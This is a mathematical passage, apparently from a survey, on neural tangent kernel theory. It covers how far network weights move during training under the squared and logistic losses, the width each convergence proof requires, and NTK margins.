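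Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ in the limit of infinite width. Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For a version of the network with biases, *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Satpathi and Srikant, 2021) shows that $\lambda_0$ is proportional, up to a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$, to the smallest angle between any two inputs, measured after appending a constant 1 to each input for the bias. So two nearly identical photographs in a data set are enough to make $\lambda_0$ tiny.

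Suppose for now that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above $\lambda_0/2$ during training. The errors on the training set follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}(f-y)=-\frac1n K_t\,(f-y),$$

where $K_t$ is the kernel matrix at time $t$, so the squared error decays exponentially:

$$\|f(t)-y\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t/n}\,\|f(0)-y\|^2 .$$

The weights slow down as the error shrinks. Each vector $w_r$ moves at a speed of at most $\|f-y\|/\sqrt{nm}$. The error itself, as opposed to its square, decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t/2n}$, and the integral of that exponential over all time is $2n/\lambda_0$. Even if training runs forever, $w_r$ therefore moves by at most

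$$\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|f(0)-y\|}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}.$$

With labels of $\pm1$ and a zero starting output, this is $2n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$. The paper's corresponding lemma lacks the factor of 2 because the proof integrates the decay rate of the squared error instead of that of the error. The mistake affects only the constants.

The last step is to show that such a short movement hardly changes the kernel. In this network, the entry of $K$ for two inputs depends on the weights only through the fraction of neurons that are active on both. If no $w_r$ has moved by more than $R$, a neuron can have switched on or off at input $x_i$ only if $w_r\cdot x_i$ started between $-R$ and $R$. Since $w_r\cdot x_i$ starts as a standard Gaussian, this has probability at most about $0.8R$. A switch at either input can change the entry, so each entry of $K$ changes by at most about $1.6R$ on average.

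The smallest eigenvalue can't fall by more than the sum of the absolute changes in all $n^2$ entries. If $R$ is below a small constant times $\lambda_0/n^2$, the eigenvalue very probably falls by less than $\lambda_0/4$. It starts above $\tfrac34\lambda_0$ if the width is at least of order $(n/\lambda_0)^2\log n$, so it stays above $\lambda_0/2$, which was the assumption at the start of the argument.

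### The first-exit argument

As it stands, this reasoning is circular. The error decays because the eigenvalue stays large, the eigenvalue stays large because the weights move little, and the weights move little because the error decays.

We can resolve this circularity with a proof by contradiction. Let $R$ be the largest movement per neuron that still guarantees an eigenvalue above $\lambda_0/2$, and let $R'$ be the largest movement possible while the error decays at the rate above. We choose a width large enough that $R'<R$. Suppose some neuron eventually moves by $R$, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, every neuron was within $R$ of its start, so the eigenvalue stayed above $\lambda_0/2$, the error decayed, and no neuron moved further than $R'$. Gradient flow moves the weights continuously, so they can't jump from $R'$ to $R$. This contradicts the assumption that some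 neuron moves by $R$, so all three statements hold for all time.

For finite steps, Du and colleagues replaced this argument with induction on the number of steps. If the learning rate $\eta$ is at most of order $\lambda_0/n$, each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by $1-\eta\lambda_0/2n$.

The condition $R'<R$ also sets the minimum width. It requires $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$ to be smaller than a constant times $\lambda_0/n^2$, so $\sqrt m$ must exceed a multiple of $n^3/\lambda_0^2$, and $m$ must be at least of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$. The proof is loose in at least one place, since it adds up the changes in all entries of $K$ as if they all lowered the smallest eigenvalue together.

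The result needs this large width, but it covers training of any length. Jacot and colleagues had shown that the kernel stays constant over any fixed period, which leaves open whether it drifts later. Exponential decay rules out such drift because almost all of the weights' movement happens early.

Du and colleagues also trained such networks on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. In wider networks, the largest distance that any neuron's weights moved was smaller, and fewer neurons switched on or off.

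### The distance at the end of training

The bound on each neuron gives a poor estimate of the total distance the weights move. If each of the $m$ neurons moves by at most $2n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$, the whole weight matrix moves by at most $2n/\lambda_0$ in Frobenius norm. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\lambda_0=0.1$, this bound is 20,000. The linearised model gives a much smaller number.

Let $J$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the gradients of the outputs at initialisation, so that $K=JJ^\top$. If the output starts at zero, the error at time $t$ is $-e^{-tK/n}y$, and the weights move according to

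$$\dot\theta=\frac1n J^\top e^{-tK/n}\,y .$$

The integral of $\frac1n e^{-tK/n}$ over all time is $K^{-1}$. The total movement is therefore $J^\top K^{-1}y$, and its squared length is

$$\|\theta_\infty-\theta_0\|^2=y^\top K^{-1}JJ^\top K^{-1}y=y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) derived this with finite steps in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. A geometric series replaces the integral, and the learning rate cancels, so any constant learning rate small enough for training to converge gives the same final weights in the linearised model. If the output doesn't start at zero, $y-f(0)$ replaces $y$ in the formula.

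With labels of $\pm1$, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is at most $n/\lambda_0$, so the distance in the example above is at most 100 instead of 20,000. The estimate from individual neurons is so much larger because it combines the largest possible gradient with the slowest possible decay. These don't occur together, because errors along an eigenvector of $K$ with a larger eigenvalue produce larger gradients but also decay faster.

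A similar argument works for the real network and bounds the length of the whole path. Under gradient flow, the error falls by at least $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for each unit of distance the weights travel, where $\lambda$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue during training. The error can't fall by more than its starting value, so

$$\sqrt\lambda\times(\text{length of the path})\le\|f(0)-y\| .$$

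Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved inequalities of this kind, with other constants, for gradient descent with finite steps and both ReLU and smooth activations. For random inputs and labels of $\pm1$, the total length of the path, not just the distance between its endpoints, is at most of order $\sqrt n$, while the starting weights have norm about $\sqrt{md}$.

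A wide real network also ends up near the endpoint of the linearised model. Arora and colleagues proved that the real network's distance from initialisation is at most $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ plus two corrections. One comes from the random starting output, which they made small by scaling down the starting weights instead of pairing neurons, and the other vanishes as the width grows. Satpathi and Srikant bounded the gap between the trained weights and the linearised model's endpoint. They proved that it shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/4}$ under gradient flow and at least as fast as $m^{-1/8}$ for finite steps.

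### How much each layer's norm grows

The same quantity gives the growth of the layer norms. In a homogeneous network, every trained layer gains squared norm at the speed $\frac2n\sum_i f_i(y_i-f_i)$. Let $\lambda_j$ and $v_j$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of $K$, and let $c_j=v_j^\top y$ be the part of the labels that lies along $v_j$. If the kernel is constant and the output starts at zero, the output along $v_j$ is $c_j(1-e^{-\lambda_jt/n})$ and the remaining error is $c_je^{-\lambda_jt/n}$. The total growth of each layer is then

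$$\sum_j c_j^2\int_0^\infty\frac2n\left(e^{-\lambda_jt/n}-e^{-2\lambda_jt/n}\right)dt=\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}=y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

To leading order in the width, each layer's squared norm therefore grows by exactly the squared distance that all trained layers move together.

In fact, the two quantities agree throughout training. In the linearised model started from zero output, $f=J(\theta-\theta_0)$, so

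$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2=2\langle\theta-\theta_0,\dot\theta\rangle=\frac2n\sum_i f_i(y_i-f_i),$$

which is also the speed at which each layer gains squared norm. Both quantities start at zero and grow at the same rate. At time $t$ they both equal

$$\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_jt/n}\right)^2 .$$

The growth formula is exact for a homogeneous network, so the only approximation is in the outputs. The network's outputs differ from the linearised model's by order $1/\sqrt m$.

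In the two-layer linear example from the previous section, the label was 1 and the kernel was 2, so $y^\top K^{-1}y=\tfrac12$. This matches both the gain of each layer and the squared distance moved.

As in that example, second-order movement along the starting weights lets the squared norm of each of the $L$ layers grow by $y^\top K^{-1}y$, even though the squared distances that the layers move add up to only that amount. If only one layer trains, as in the network that Arora and colleagues studied, its squared norm grows by the squared distance it moves.

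The distance formula still holds for tanh networks in the kernel regime, but the statement about layer norms doesn't, because Euler's identity fails for the hidden layers.

### Which labels are cheap to fit?

In the sum $\sum_jc_j^2/\lambda_j$, fitting one unit of squared label along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ adds $1/\lambda_j$ to the squared distance. The weights therefore move farther to fit labels of the same size along eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues.

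The two nearly identical inputs from earlier have kernel values of 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Fitting one of them alone to a label of $\pm1$ takes a squared distance of 1. If both have the same label, fitting both takes $2/1.9\approx1.05$, so the second point adds very little. If they have opposite labels, fitting both takes $2/0.1=20$, because only the small difference between the two gradients can move the outputs apart. If all the inputs are orthogonal, the kernel matrix of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network is half the identity, and every point adds 2 to the squared distance whatever its label.

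If each label is an independent coin flip, $c_j^2$ averages 1 for every eigenvector, so the expected squared distance is the sum of all the $1/\lambda_j$, and the smallest eigenvalues dominate it. Arora and colleagues computed the projections of the labels onto the eigenvectors for two classes of handwritten digits and two classes of small photographs. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Networks also fitted the true labels faster, as expected if the error along $v_j$ decays like $e^{-\lambda_jt/n}$. Training was extremely slow when the labels were the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

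For some labels, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ stays bounded as the number of data points $n$ grows. Arora and colleagues proved that it is at most 9 for every $n$ if $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$ for a vector $\beta$ of length 1. They also used $y^\top K^{-1}y$ to bound the test error, which a later section covers.

Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured how quickly the projections of real labels fall as the eigenvalues shrink. They trained two five-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and computed kernel matrices for batches of 100 images. Except at the few largest eigenvalues, $c_j^2$ was roughly proportional to $\lambda_j^2$. Each of the remaining eigenvectors therefore adds an amount roughly proportional to $\lambda_j$ to the squared distance, rather than to $1/\lambda_j$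 as with random labels. The smallest eigenvalues, which make the distance so large for random labels, add very little to it for real ones.

Their explanation is that similar images tend to have similar labels. For two inputs at a small angle $\varphi$, the small eigenvalue is proportional to $\varphi$, and the component of the labels along its eigenvector is proportional to the difference between the two labels. If that difference is also at most proportional to $\varphi$, its square is of order $\varphi^2$, the scaling they observed. The explanation fails for mislabelled images because two nearly identical inputs can then have opposite labels.

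Marreddy and Liu also looked at the error $f-y$, which includes the random starting output. Its squared projections were proportional to $\lambda_j$ rather than $\lambda_j^2$. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ leaves a constant, so with an ordinary random start every eigenvector adds about the same amount to the squared distance, and the total grows in proportion to $n$. If this scaling holds for larger data sets, most of the distance in such a network comes from undoing its random starting function, which is another reason to start from zero output.

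Their results also show how pessimistic $\lambda_0$ is as a guide to training speed. For a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, the bound $e^{-\lambda_0t/n}$ hardly fell over a period in which the actual loss dropped quickly, because real labels have only small components along the slow directions. Fitting those components requires the most weight movement for their size, but most of that movement happens late in training, so stopping before convergence avoids most of it.

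### A machine-checked version

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gave a complete proof of the stay-close argument in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions. The proof includes the first-exit argument. An earlier version assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, so the circular part of the reasoning was added last.

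The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, both of whose layers train under the squared loss with the usual division by $\sqrt m$. It assumes the following:

- The activation is smooth and bounded, and its slope is bounded and doesn't change abruptly. Zhu proved these properties for tanh in Lean. The ReLU doesn't qualify.
- The biases stay fixed during training, and the inputs have bounded length.
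- Paired initialisation makes the output start at exactly zero.
- The infinite-width kernel matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_0>0$.
- The width exceeds explicit thresholds that depend on $n$, $\lambda_0$, the labels and the allowed probability of failure $\delta$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting weights, gradient flow then exists, is unique, and satisfies

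$$\|f(t)-y\|^2\le\|y\|^2\,e^{-\lambda_0t/2n}.$$

The rate is half that of Du and colleagues because the proof guarantees only $\lambda_0/2$ for the smallest eigenvalue at the start and allows it to halve again during training. For tanh with unit-length inputs and labels of $\pm1$, the general bound on each neuron's movement works out at

$$\frac{12\,n}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}.$$

This has the same form as the ReLU bound, with a larger constant.

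The proof needs this movement to be less than $\lambda_0/(56n)$ so that the kernel stays close enough to its starting value. The width must therefore exceed $(672\,n^2/\lambda_0^2)^2$. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu estimated $\lambda_0$ numerically at 0.048 to 0.066, depending on the draw. The median $\lambda_0$ requires a width of about $2.5\times10^{15}$, and the smallest requires $5.4\times10^{15}$. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the corresponding widths are $1.0\times10^{16}$ and $5.5\times10^{16}$. A network that meets the first of these width requirements has more than $2\times10^{16}$ weights to fit 16 numbers, and none of its neurons moves by more than about 0.00007.

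Almost all of this width is needed to control how far the kernel drifts during training. For 16 inputs, a width of only about $2\times10^8$ ensures that the random kernel starts close enough to its infinite-width limit. In a numerical comparison, Zhu found that the standard estimate for this step is 36 to 53 times too large, but a sharper estimate wouldn't reduce the width the whole theorem needs.

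Zhu also examined how the choice of distance affects the proof that the network stays close to its linearised model. That proof bounds the network's second derivative and multiplies the bound by the square of the movement. With Euclidean length, the second derivative is of order $1/\sqrt m$, and so is the resulting error. If movement is instead measured by the neuron that moves furthest, the second derivative can be of order $\sqrt m$, and the same argument gives no useful bound. This is because many tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction are small by this measure but not in Euclidean length.

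### How wide does the network have to be?

The early proofs required very large widths. In 2018 Du and colleagues needed a width of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$. This improved on an earlier proof by Li and Liang, in which the required width grew with the accuracy demanded of the fit. In 2019 Arora and colleagues needed a width of at least $n^7/\lambda_0^4$, but their proof also described the training curve precisely. In the same year Lee and colleagues proved that networks of any depth follow their linearised models as the width grows, but they didn't say how wide a network must be for $n$ data points. According to *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed at about that time that a polynomial width is also enough for networks with many layers.

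Oymak and Soltanolkotabi greatly reduced the requirement by counting weights instead of neurons. For smooth activations and random inputs, they needed the number of weights $md$ to exceed a multiple of $n^2$. For the ReLU, they needed $\sqrt{md}$ to exceed a multiple of $n^2/d$.

Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, expressed several of these results in comparable terms and improved on them. The table assumes a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer and random inputs on the unit sphere. For such inputs, $\lambda_0$ stays above a constant. The table omits constants and logarithms, so the last column shows only orders of magnitude.

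| Source | Width required | With $n=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $n^6$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | $n^4/d^3$ | $10^7$ |
| Razborov | $n^4/d^4$, and at least $n$ | $10^4$ |
| Minimum needed to fit arbitrary labels at all | $n/d$ | $10$ |

The requirement has fallen by twenty orders of magnitude in this example, which suggests that the original $n^6$ came from the proof technique. Experiments support this. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi found that gradient descent fits the data once the number of weights exceeds $n$ by a constant factor, and Razborov concluded from experiments on synthetic data that convergence extends well beyond the kernel regime. A network too narrow for these theorems may therefore still reach zero training error, but its distance from initialisation needn't be close to $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$.

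Near-duplicates in real data also make $\lambda_0$ smaller than it is for random points on a sphere, so a requirement that contains $1/\lambda_0^4$ becomes very large. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, avoid $\lambda_0$ by stopping training early. For deep networks with smooth activations, they bound the mean squared difference between the network's function and that of infinite-width kernel training by a constant times $d\,S_T^4/m$, where $S_T$ is the effective training time and the constant grows exponentially with depth. To keep this bound small, the width has to grow with the fourth power of the training time, however close together the inputs are.

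*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) leaves the kernel regime but gives a weaker guarantee. It allows most layers to be narrow as long as one block near the output is wide, but it proves only that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and which need not fit the data. Under the squared loss, a guarantee of zero training error still relies mostly on the smallest eigenvalue, because the network must match every label exactly, including any part that lies along the direction that gradient descent learns most slowly.

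## Why do the norms keep growing under the logistic loss?

When a network can separate the two classes, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, so training does not settle at a minimum as it does under the squared loss. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weight norm, but more and more slowly, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

A single data point with label 1 shows how slowly. If the kernel stays at a constant $k$ and the output starts at zero, gradient flow gives

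$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{k}{1+e^{f}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{f}+f-1=kt .$$

Once $f$ exceeds a few units, it is close to $\log(kt)$, so training a thousand times longer adds only about 7.

In the earlier two-layer linear network of width $m=10{,}000$, each layer's squared norm is $\sqrt{m^2+mf^2}$ and the kernel is $2\sqrt{1+f^2/m}$. Both formulas hold under any loss, so the output $f$ determines the rest of the table.

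| Training time | Output | Gain in squared norm, each layer | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $10^3$ | 7.6 | 29 | 2.006 |
| $10^6$ | 14.5 | 105 | 2.021 |
| $10^{12}$ | 28.4 | 394 | 2.079 |

The gain never stops growing under the logistic loss, whereas under the squared loss it stopped at 0.5. But the kernel doubles only when the output reaches 173, which takes a training time of about $4\times10^{74}$. A single data point is the most favourable case because no other points conflict with it. For a real data set, the growth also depends on the NTK margin $\gamma$.

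### The comparison argument

With many data points, the logistic loss gives no closed formula for the weights during training. The comparison argument instead tracks the distance between the current weights and fixed reference weights $\bar\theta$, which are chosen to have a low loss and lie close to initialisation.

Start with the linearised model, and suppose that the gradient of each output has length at most 1 and that the learning rate $\eta$ is at most 1. One step changes the squared distance to the reference as follows:

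$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2=\|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2-2\eta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t),\theta_t-\bar\theta\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|^2 .$$

The loss of a linear model is convex in the weights, so the inner product is at least $\mathcal L(\theta_t)-\mathcal L(\bar\theta)$. For the last term, the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1 and never larger than the loss itself. The squared gradient is therefore at most $\mathcal L(\theta_t)$, and the last term cancels at most half of the decrease. What remains is

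$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2\le\|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2-\eta\,\mathcal L(\theta_t)+2\eta\,\mathcal L(\bar\theta).$$

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, proved the same inequality for wide ReLU networks of any depth, with a 3 in place of the 2. While the current loss is more than three times the reference loss, every step brings the weights closer to the reference.

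Now add up the steps. The squared distances cancel in pairs, the learning rates add up to the effective training time $S_T$, and

$$\|\theta_T-\bar\theta\|^2+\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\,\mathcal L(\theta_t)\;\le\;\|\theta_0-\bar\theta\|^2+3\,S_T\,\mathcal L(\bar\theta).$$

It remains to choose the reference. Let $v$ be the unit direction that achieves the margin $\gamma$, and set $\bar\theta=\theta_0+\lambda v$. In the linearised model with zero starting output, every $q_i=y_if_i$ is then at least $\lambda\gamma$, so the reference loss is at most $e^{-\lambda\gamma}$. A larger $\lambda$ puts the reference further away but lowers its loss exponentially. With $\lambda=\log(S_T)/\gamma$ the reference loss is at most $1/S_T$, and the right-hand side is at most

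$$\frac{(\log S_T)^2}{\gamma^2}+3 .$$

The current weights are therefore within about $\log(S_T)/\gamma$ of the reference, which itself lies $\log(S_T)/\gamma$ from the start. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{2\log S_T}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is about 138 for $S_T=1{,}000$ and 276 for $S_T=1{,}000{,}000$. Squaring the training time only doubles it.

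The same sum bounds the average loss by $\left((\log S_T)^2/\gamma^2+3\right)/S_T$. For $\gamma=0.1$, this bound is 4.8 at $S_T=1{,}000$, which is useless because the loss starts at 0.69, and 0.019 at $S_T=1{,}000{,}000$. The bound is informative only when the training time is well above $1/\gamma^2$.

Early in training, a different reference gives a better bound on the distance. The starting weights can serve as their own reference, with distance zero and loss $\log 2$, which gives

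$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\le\sqrt{3\,S_T\log2}.$$

This bound doesn't require a margin, so it holds even for labels that the model can't separate. In the example it is 46 at $S_T=1{,}000$, and the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two at about $S_T=20{,}000$.

The logarithmic bound is of the right order, and in the long run it overestimates how far the weights move by a factor of at most about two. No direction has a margin larger than $\gamma$, so when the weights are at distance $D$, at least one training point has $q_i\le\gamma D$. That point alone keeps the loss above $\frac1n\log(1+e^{-\gamma D})$. Training reduces the loss to roughly $(\log S_T)^2/(\gamma^2S_T)$, so the distance must be at least $\log(S_T)/\gamma$ minus a correction that hardly grows with time.

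Under the squared loss, fitting labels of $\pm1$ exactly takes a distance of $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ and makes every $q_i$ equal to 1, so $1/\gamma$ is at most $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$. It can be much smaller, because the margin only requires each $q_i$ to be at least 1. In a homogeneous network in the kernel regime, each layer's gain in squared norm still matches the total squared distance moved, and under the logistic loss both are of order $(\log S_T)^2/\gamma^2$.

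### From one hidden layer to deep networks

The argument for neural networks goes back to *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019), which studied a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs. By Euler's identity, this network's output equals the inner product of its weights with the gradient of the output at those weights. At each step, Ji and Telgarsky could therefore replace the network with a linear function, defined by the current gradients, that matches it exactly at the current weights. Their per-step inequality thus has no linearisation error.

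The difficulty is now in the reference, whose loss depends on the current gradients. These change as neurons switch on and off, so Ji and Telgarsky had to show that few neurons switch. Each step moves the weights along $v$ by at least about $\gamma\eta$ times the average slope of the loss. A limit on the distance therefore limits the sum of these slopes, which in turn limits how far each neuron moves. A proof by contradiction, like the first-exit argument for the squared loss, removes the circularity.

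The result holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$ for any learning rate up to 1. To reach an average loss of $\epsilon$, it requires a width of

$$m\ge\frac{4096\,\lambda^2}{\gamma^6},\qquad \lambda=\frac{4}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2\log(4n/\delta)}+\log(4/\epsilon)\right),$$

and no neuron then moves by more than $4\lambda/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. Their $\gamma$ comes with an extra condition, which is that no single neuron contributes more than its share to the separating direction. From an ordinary margin $\gamma$, they can guarantee only $\gamma^2$ under this condition.

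The required width grows only polylogarithmically with the number of data points $n$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=\epsilon=0.01$, it is about $8.0\times10^{14}$ with a thousand points and $9.9\times10^{14}$ with a million. The margin matters far more. At $\gamma=0.5$, the required width for a thousand points falls to about $2\times10^9$. All of these widths are still far beyond any real network.

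In a deep network, the inner product of the weights with the gradient is $L$ times the output, so the exact replacement no longer works. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses the ordinary linearisation instead and accepts an error. Suppose this error is at most $e$ on every training point. The per-step inequality multiplies each error by the size of the loss's slope at that point, which is no larger than the loss. The errors therefore contribute at most $2\eta e\,\mathcal L(\theta_t)$ in total, and a small constant $e$, such as $1/8$, is enough.

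In an earlier proof, Cao and Gu added the error $e$ to the loss bound, so $e$ had to be as small as the target loss. The guaranteed error shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$ as the width $m$ grows, so halving the target loss multiplies the required width by at least 64. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a proof that, in the scaling used here, needs a width of order $R^8L^{22}$, where $R$ is the distance to the reference, of order $\left(\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}+\log(1/\epsilon)\right)/\gamma$.

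The reference doesn't have to classify every point correctly. If it gets a fraction $\rho$ of the points wrong, its loss rises by at most order $\rho R$, and training still brings the loss down to three times the reference loss. This matters when a few labels are wrong, because requiring the reference to fit them all would force $\gamma$ to be tiny.

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues puts the argument in its most general form. The network has $L$ trained ReLU layers and fixed output signs, its inputs have length 1, and paired initialisation makes its output start at zero. For any reference weights $\bar\theta$, let

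$$F=3\,S_T\,\mathcal L(\bar\theta)+\|\theta_0-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

and suppose that $F\ge1$. If the learning rate is at most $4/(5L)$, with a further limit that is harmless when the reference loss is low, and if the width is at least a constant times

$$L^{16}\,(\log m)^4\,\log(nL/\delta)\,F^4,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weights satisfy $\|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2\le F$ at every step up to $T$, and the losses times the learning rates add up to at most $F$. To apply this with a margin, Li and colleagues place the reference at distance $2\log(T)/\gamma$. The factor of 2 leaves room for the linearisation error, and they use the number of steps $T$ where $S_T$ would do. This makes $F$ of order $(\log T)^2/\gamma^2$, so the width must be of order

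$$\frac{L^{16}(\log T)^8}{\gamma^8},$$

apart from the other logarithms. Their bound on the test error multiplies this width by a further $n^3d$.

### Where the eighth power comes from

The exponent follows from counting how many ReLU neurons can switch on or off. Suppose the weights have moved a distance $R$. A neuron can switch if its input started within $\kappa$ of zero, and about $\kappa m$ of the $m$ neurons did. Any other neuron can switch only if its input changed by more than $\kappa$. The squared changes add up to about $R^2$, so there are at most about $R^2/\kappa^2$ of these. The two counts are equal when $\kappa=(R^2/m)^{1/3}$, which is also about the fraction of neurons that can switch.

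The change in the gradient is of the order of the square root of this fraction, or $R^{1/3}/m^{1/6}$. Multiplying it by the distance gives a linearisation error of order

$$\frac{R^{4/3}}{m^{1/6}} .$$

For the error to stay below a constant, $m$ must exceed a multiple of $R^8$, where $R$ is about $\log(T)/\gamma$. This bound covers the worst case over all weights within distance $R$. Gradient descent spreads the change in the weights over many neurons, so the $m$ actually needed is probably much lower.

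The dependence on depth has a similar origin. Li and colleagues reduced $L^{22}$ to $L^{16}$ by proving a slightly smaller linearisation error and removing a factor of $\sqrt L$ from the distance. They also list a proof by Taheri and colleagues for deep networks with smooth activations, which needs a width of order $1/\gamma^{6L+4}$, or $1/\gamma^{34}$ with five layers.

### How large is the margin?

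These widths depend on $\gamma$, which Ji and Telgarsky bounded in several cases. If the inputs are linearly separable with margin $\gamma_0$, then $\gamma$ is at least $\gamma_0/2$. If the labels are random coin flips, then $\gamma$ is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9. For 10,000 points this upper bound is 0.0022, so the weights must move hundreds of times further than they would if the distance depended only on the logarithm, and $1/\gamma^8$ is at least $1.6\times10^{21}$.

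The most informative example is the noisy 2-XOR distribution. Exactly one of the first two coordinates of the input is non-zero, with a random sign, and the label is determined by which one it is. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs independent of the label. No linear classifier can separate the two classes, because whenever $x$ is in a class, so is $-x$. The NTK can separate them with a margin $\gamma$ of at least $1/(60d)$. Since the distribution contains $2^d$ points, $1/\gamma$ grows at most logarithmically with the size of the data set.

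The example also shows that the width must grow at least like $1/\sqrt\gamma$ as the margin $\gamma$ shrinks. If $d$ is at least 20 and the width is at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$, then with probability at least one half no weight direction in the linearised model separates four points that share their last $d-2$ coordinates. The width in the theorems is much larger, of order $1/\gamma^8$. For $d=6$ the guaranteed margin is $1/360$, so $1/\gamma^8$ is about $3\times10^{20}$. Li and colleagues used networks of width 128 in their experiments on this distribution.

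### Why training outgrows any fixed width

Solving the width condition for the training time gives

$$\log T\;\lesssim\;\frac{\gamma\,m^{1/8}}{L^2}.$$

A fixed width therefore covers training only up to some finite time, and squaring that time takes 256 times the width.

A failed condition shows only that the proof no longer applies. But if the loss tends to zero, the weights must eventually leave any fixed neighbourhood of initialisation, because every $q_i$ must become arbitrarily large, and weights within a fixed distance of initialisation can change the outputs only by a bounded amount. For a fixed training time, a wide enough network stays in the kernel regime, but a network of fixed width eventually leaves it if training continues.

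Lyu and Li worked out what happens in the long run. Once gradient flow on a homogeneous network has brought the total loss below the threshold at which every point is correct, the length of the full weight vector grows like

$$\|\theta_t\|\sim(\log t)^{1/L},$$

and the loss falls like $1/\left(t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}\right)$. Each $q_i$ still has to grow like $\log t$, but multiplying all $L$ layers by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. In the kernel regime the output is linear in the movement, so the distance has to grow in proportion to $\log t$. Later, all layers grow together and a smaller increase in each is enough. The two-layer linear example contains both stages. The gain in squared norm is about $f^2/2$ while $f$ is well below $\sqrt m$, and the squared norm is about $\sqrt m\,f$ when $f$ is well above it.

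The kernel can't stay constant during this later stage. By Euler's identity, the inner product of a layer's weights with the gradient of the output is $f$, so that gradient has length at least $|f|/\|W_l\|_F$. Adding up the squares gives

$$k(x_i,x_i)\ge\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{f_i^2}{\|W_l\|_F^2}.$$

The numerator grows like $(\log t)^2$ and each denominator like $(\log t)^{2/L}$, so with two or more trained layers the kernel tends to infinity. With only one trained layer, as in Ji and Telgarsky's network, the kernel stays bounded but can still change as neurons switch on or off. According to Plenk and colleagues, *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the NTK can diverge under cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss.

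| | Squared loss | Logistic loss on separable data |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the distance | $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ | None |
| Dependence on time | Levels off exponentially | Grows like $\log(S_T)/\gamma$ in the kernel regime |
| Width that the proofs need for ReLU networks | $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ in the early proof for one hidden layer, for training of any length | $L^{16}(\log T)^8/\gamma^8$, for training up to step $T$ |
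| What ends the kernel regime | Too little width | Enough training time, at any width |

### Two ways to stay in the kernel regime

Plenk and colleagues proved that either of two changes to the training objective keeps a wide network with smooth activations close to its linearised model for all time. The gap between the network and the linearised model is at most of order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$, where $c$ depends on the architecture.

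**A penalty on the distance from initialisation.** Add $\frac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss. The penalty starts at zero and gradient flow never raises the total, so the penalty can never exceed the starting loss. With zero starting output and the averaged logistic loss, this gives

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\log2}{\beta}},$$

which is about 11.8 for $\beta=0.01$. The bound holds for any network, and the width is needed only to keep the kernel constant within that distance.

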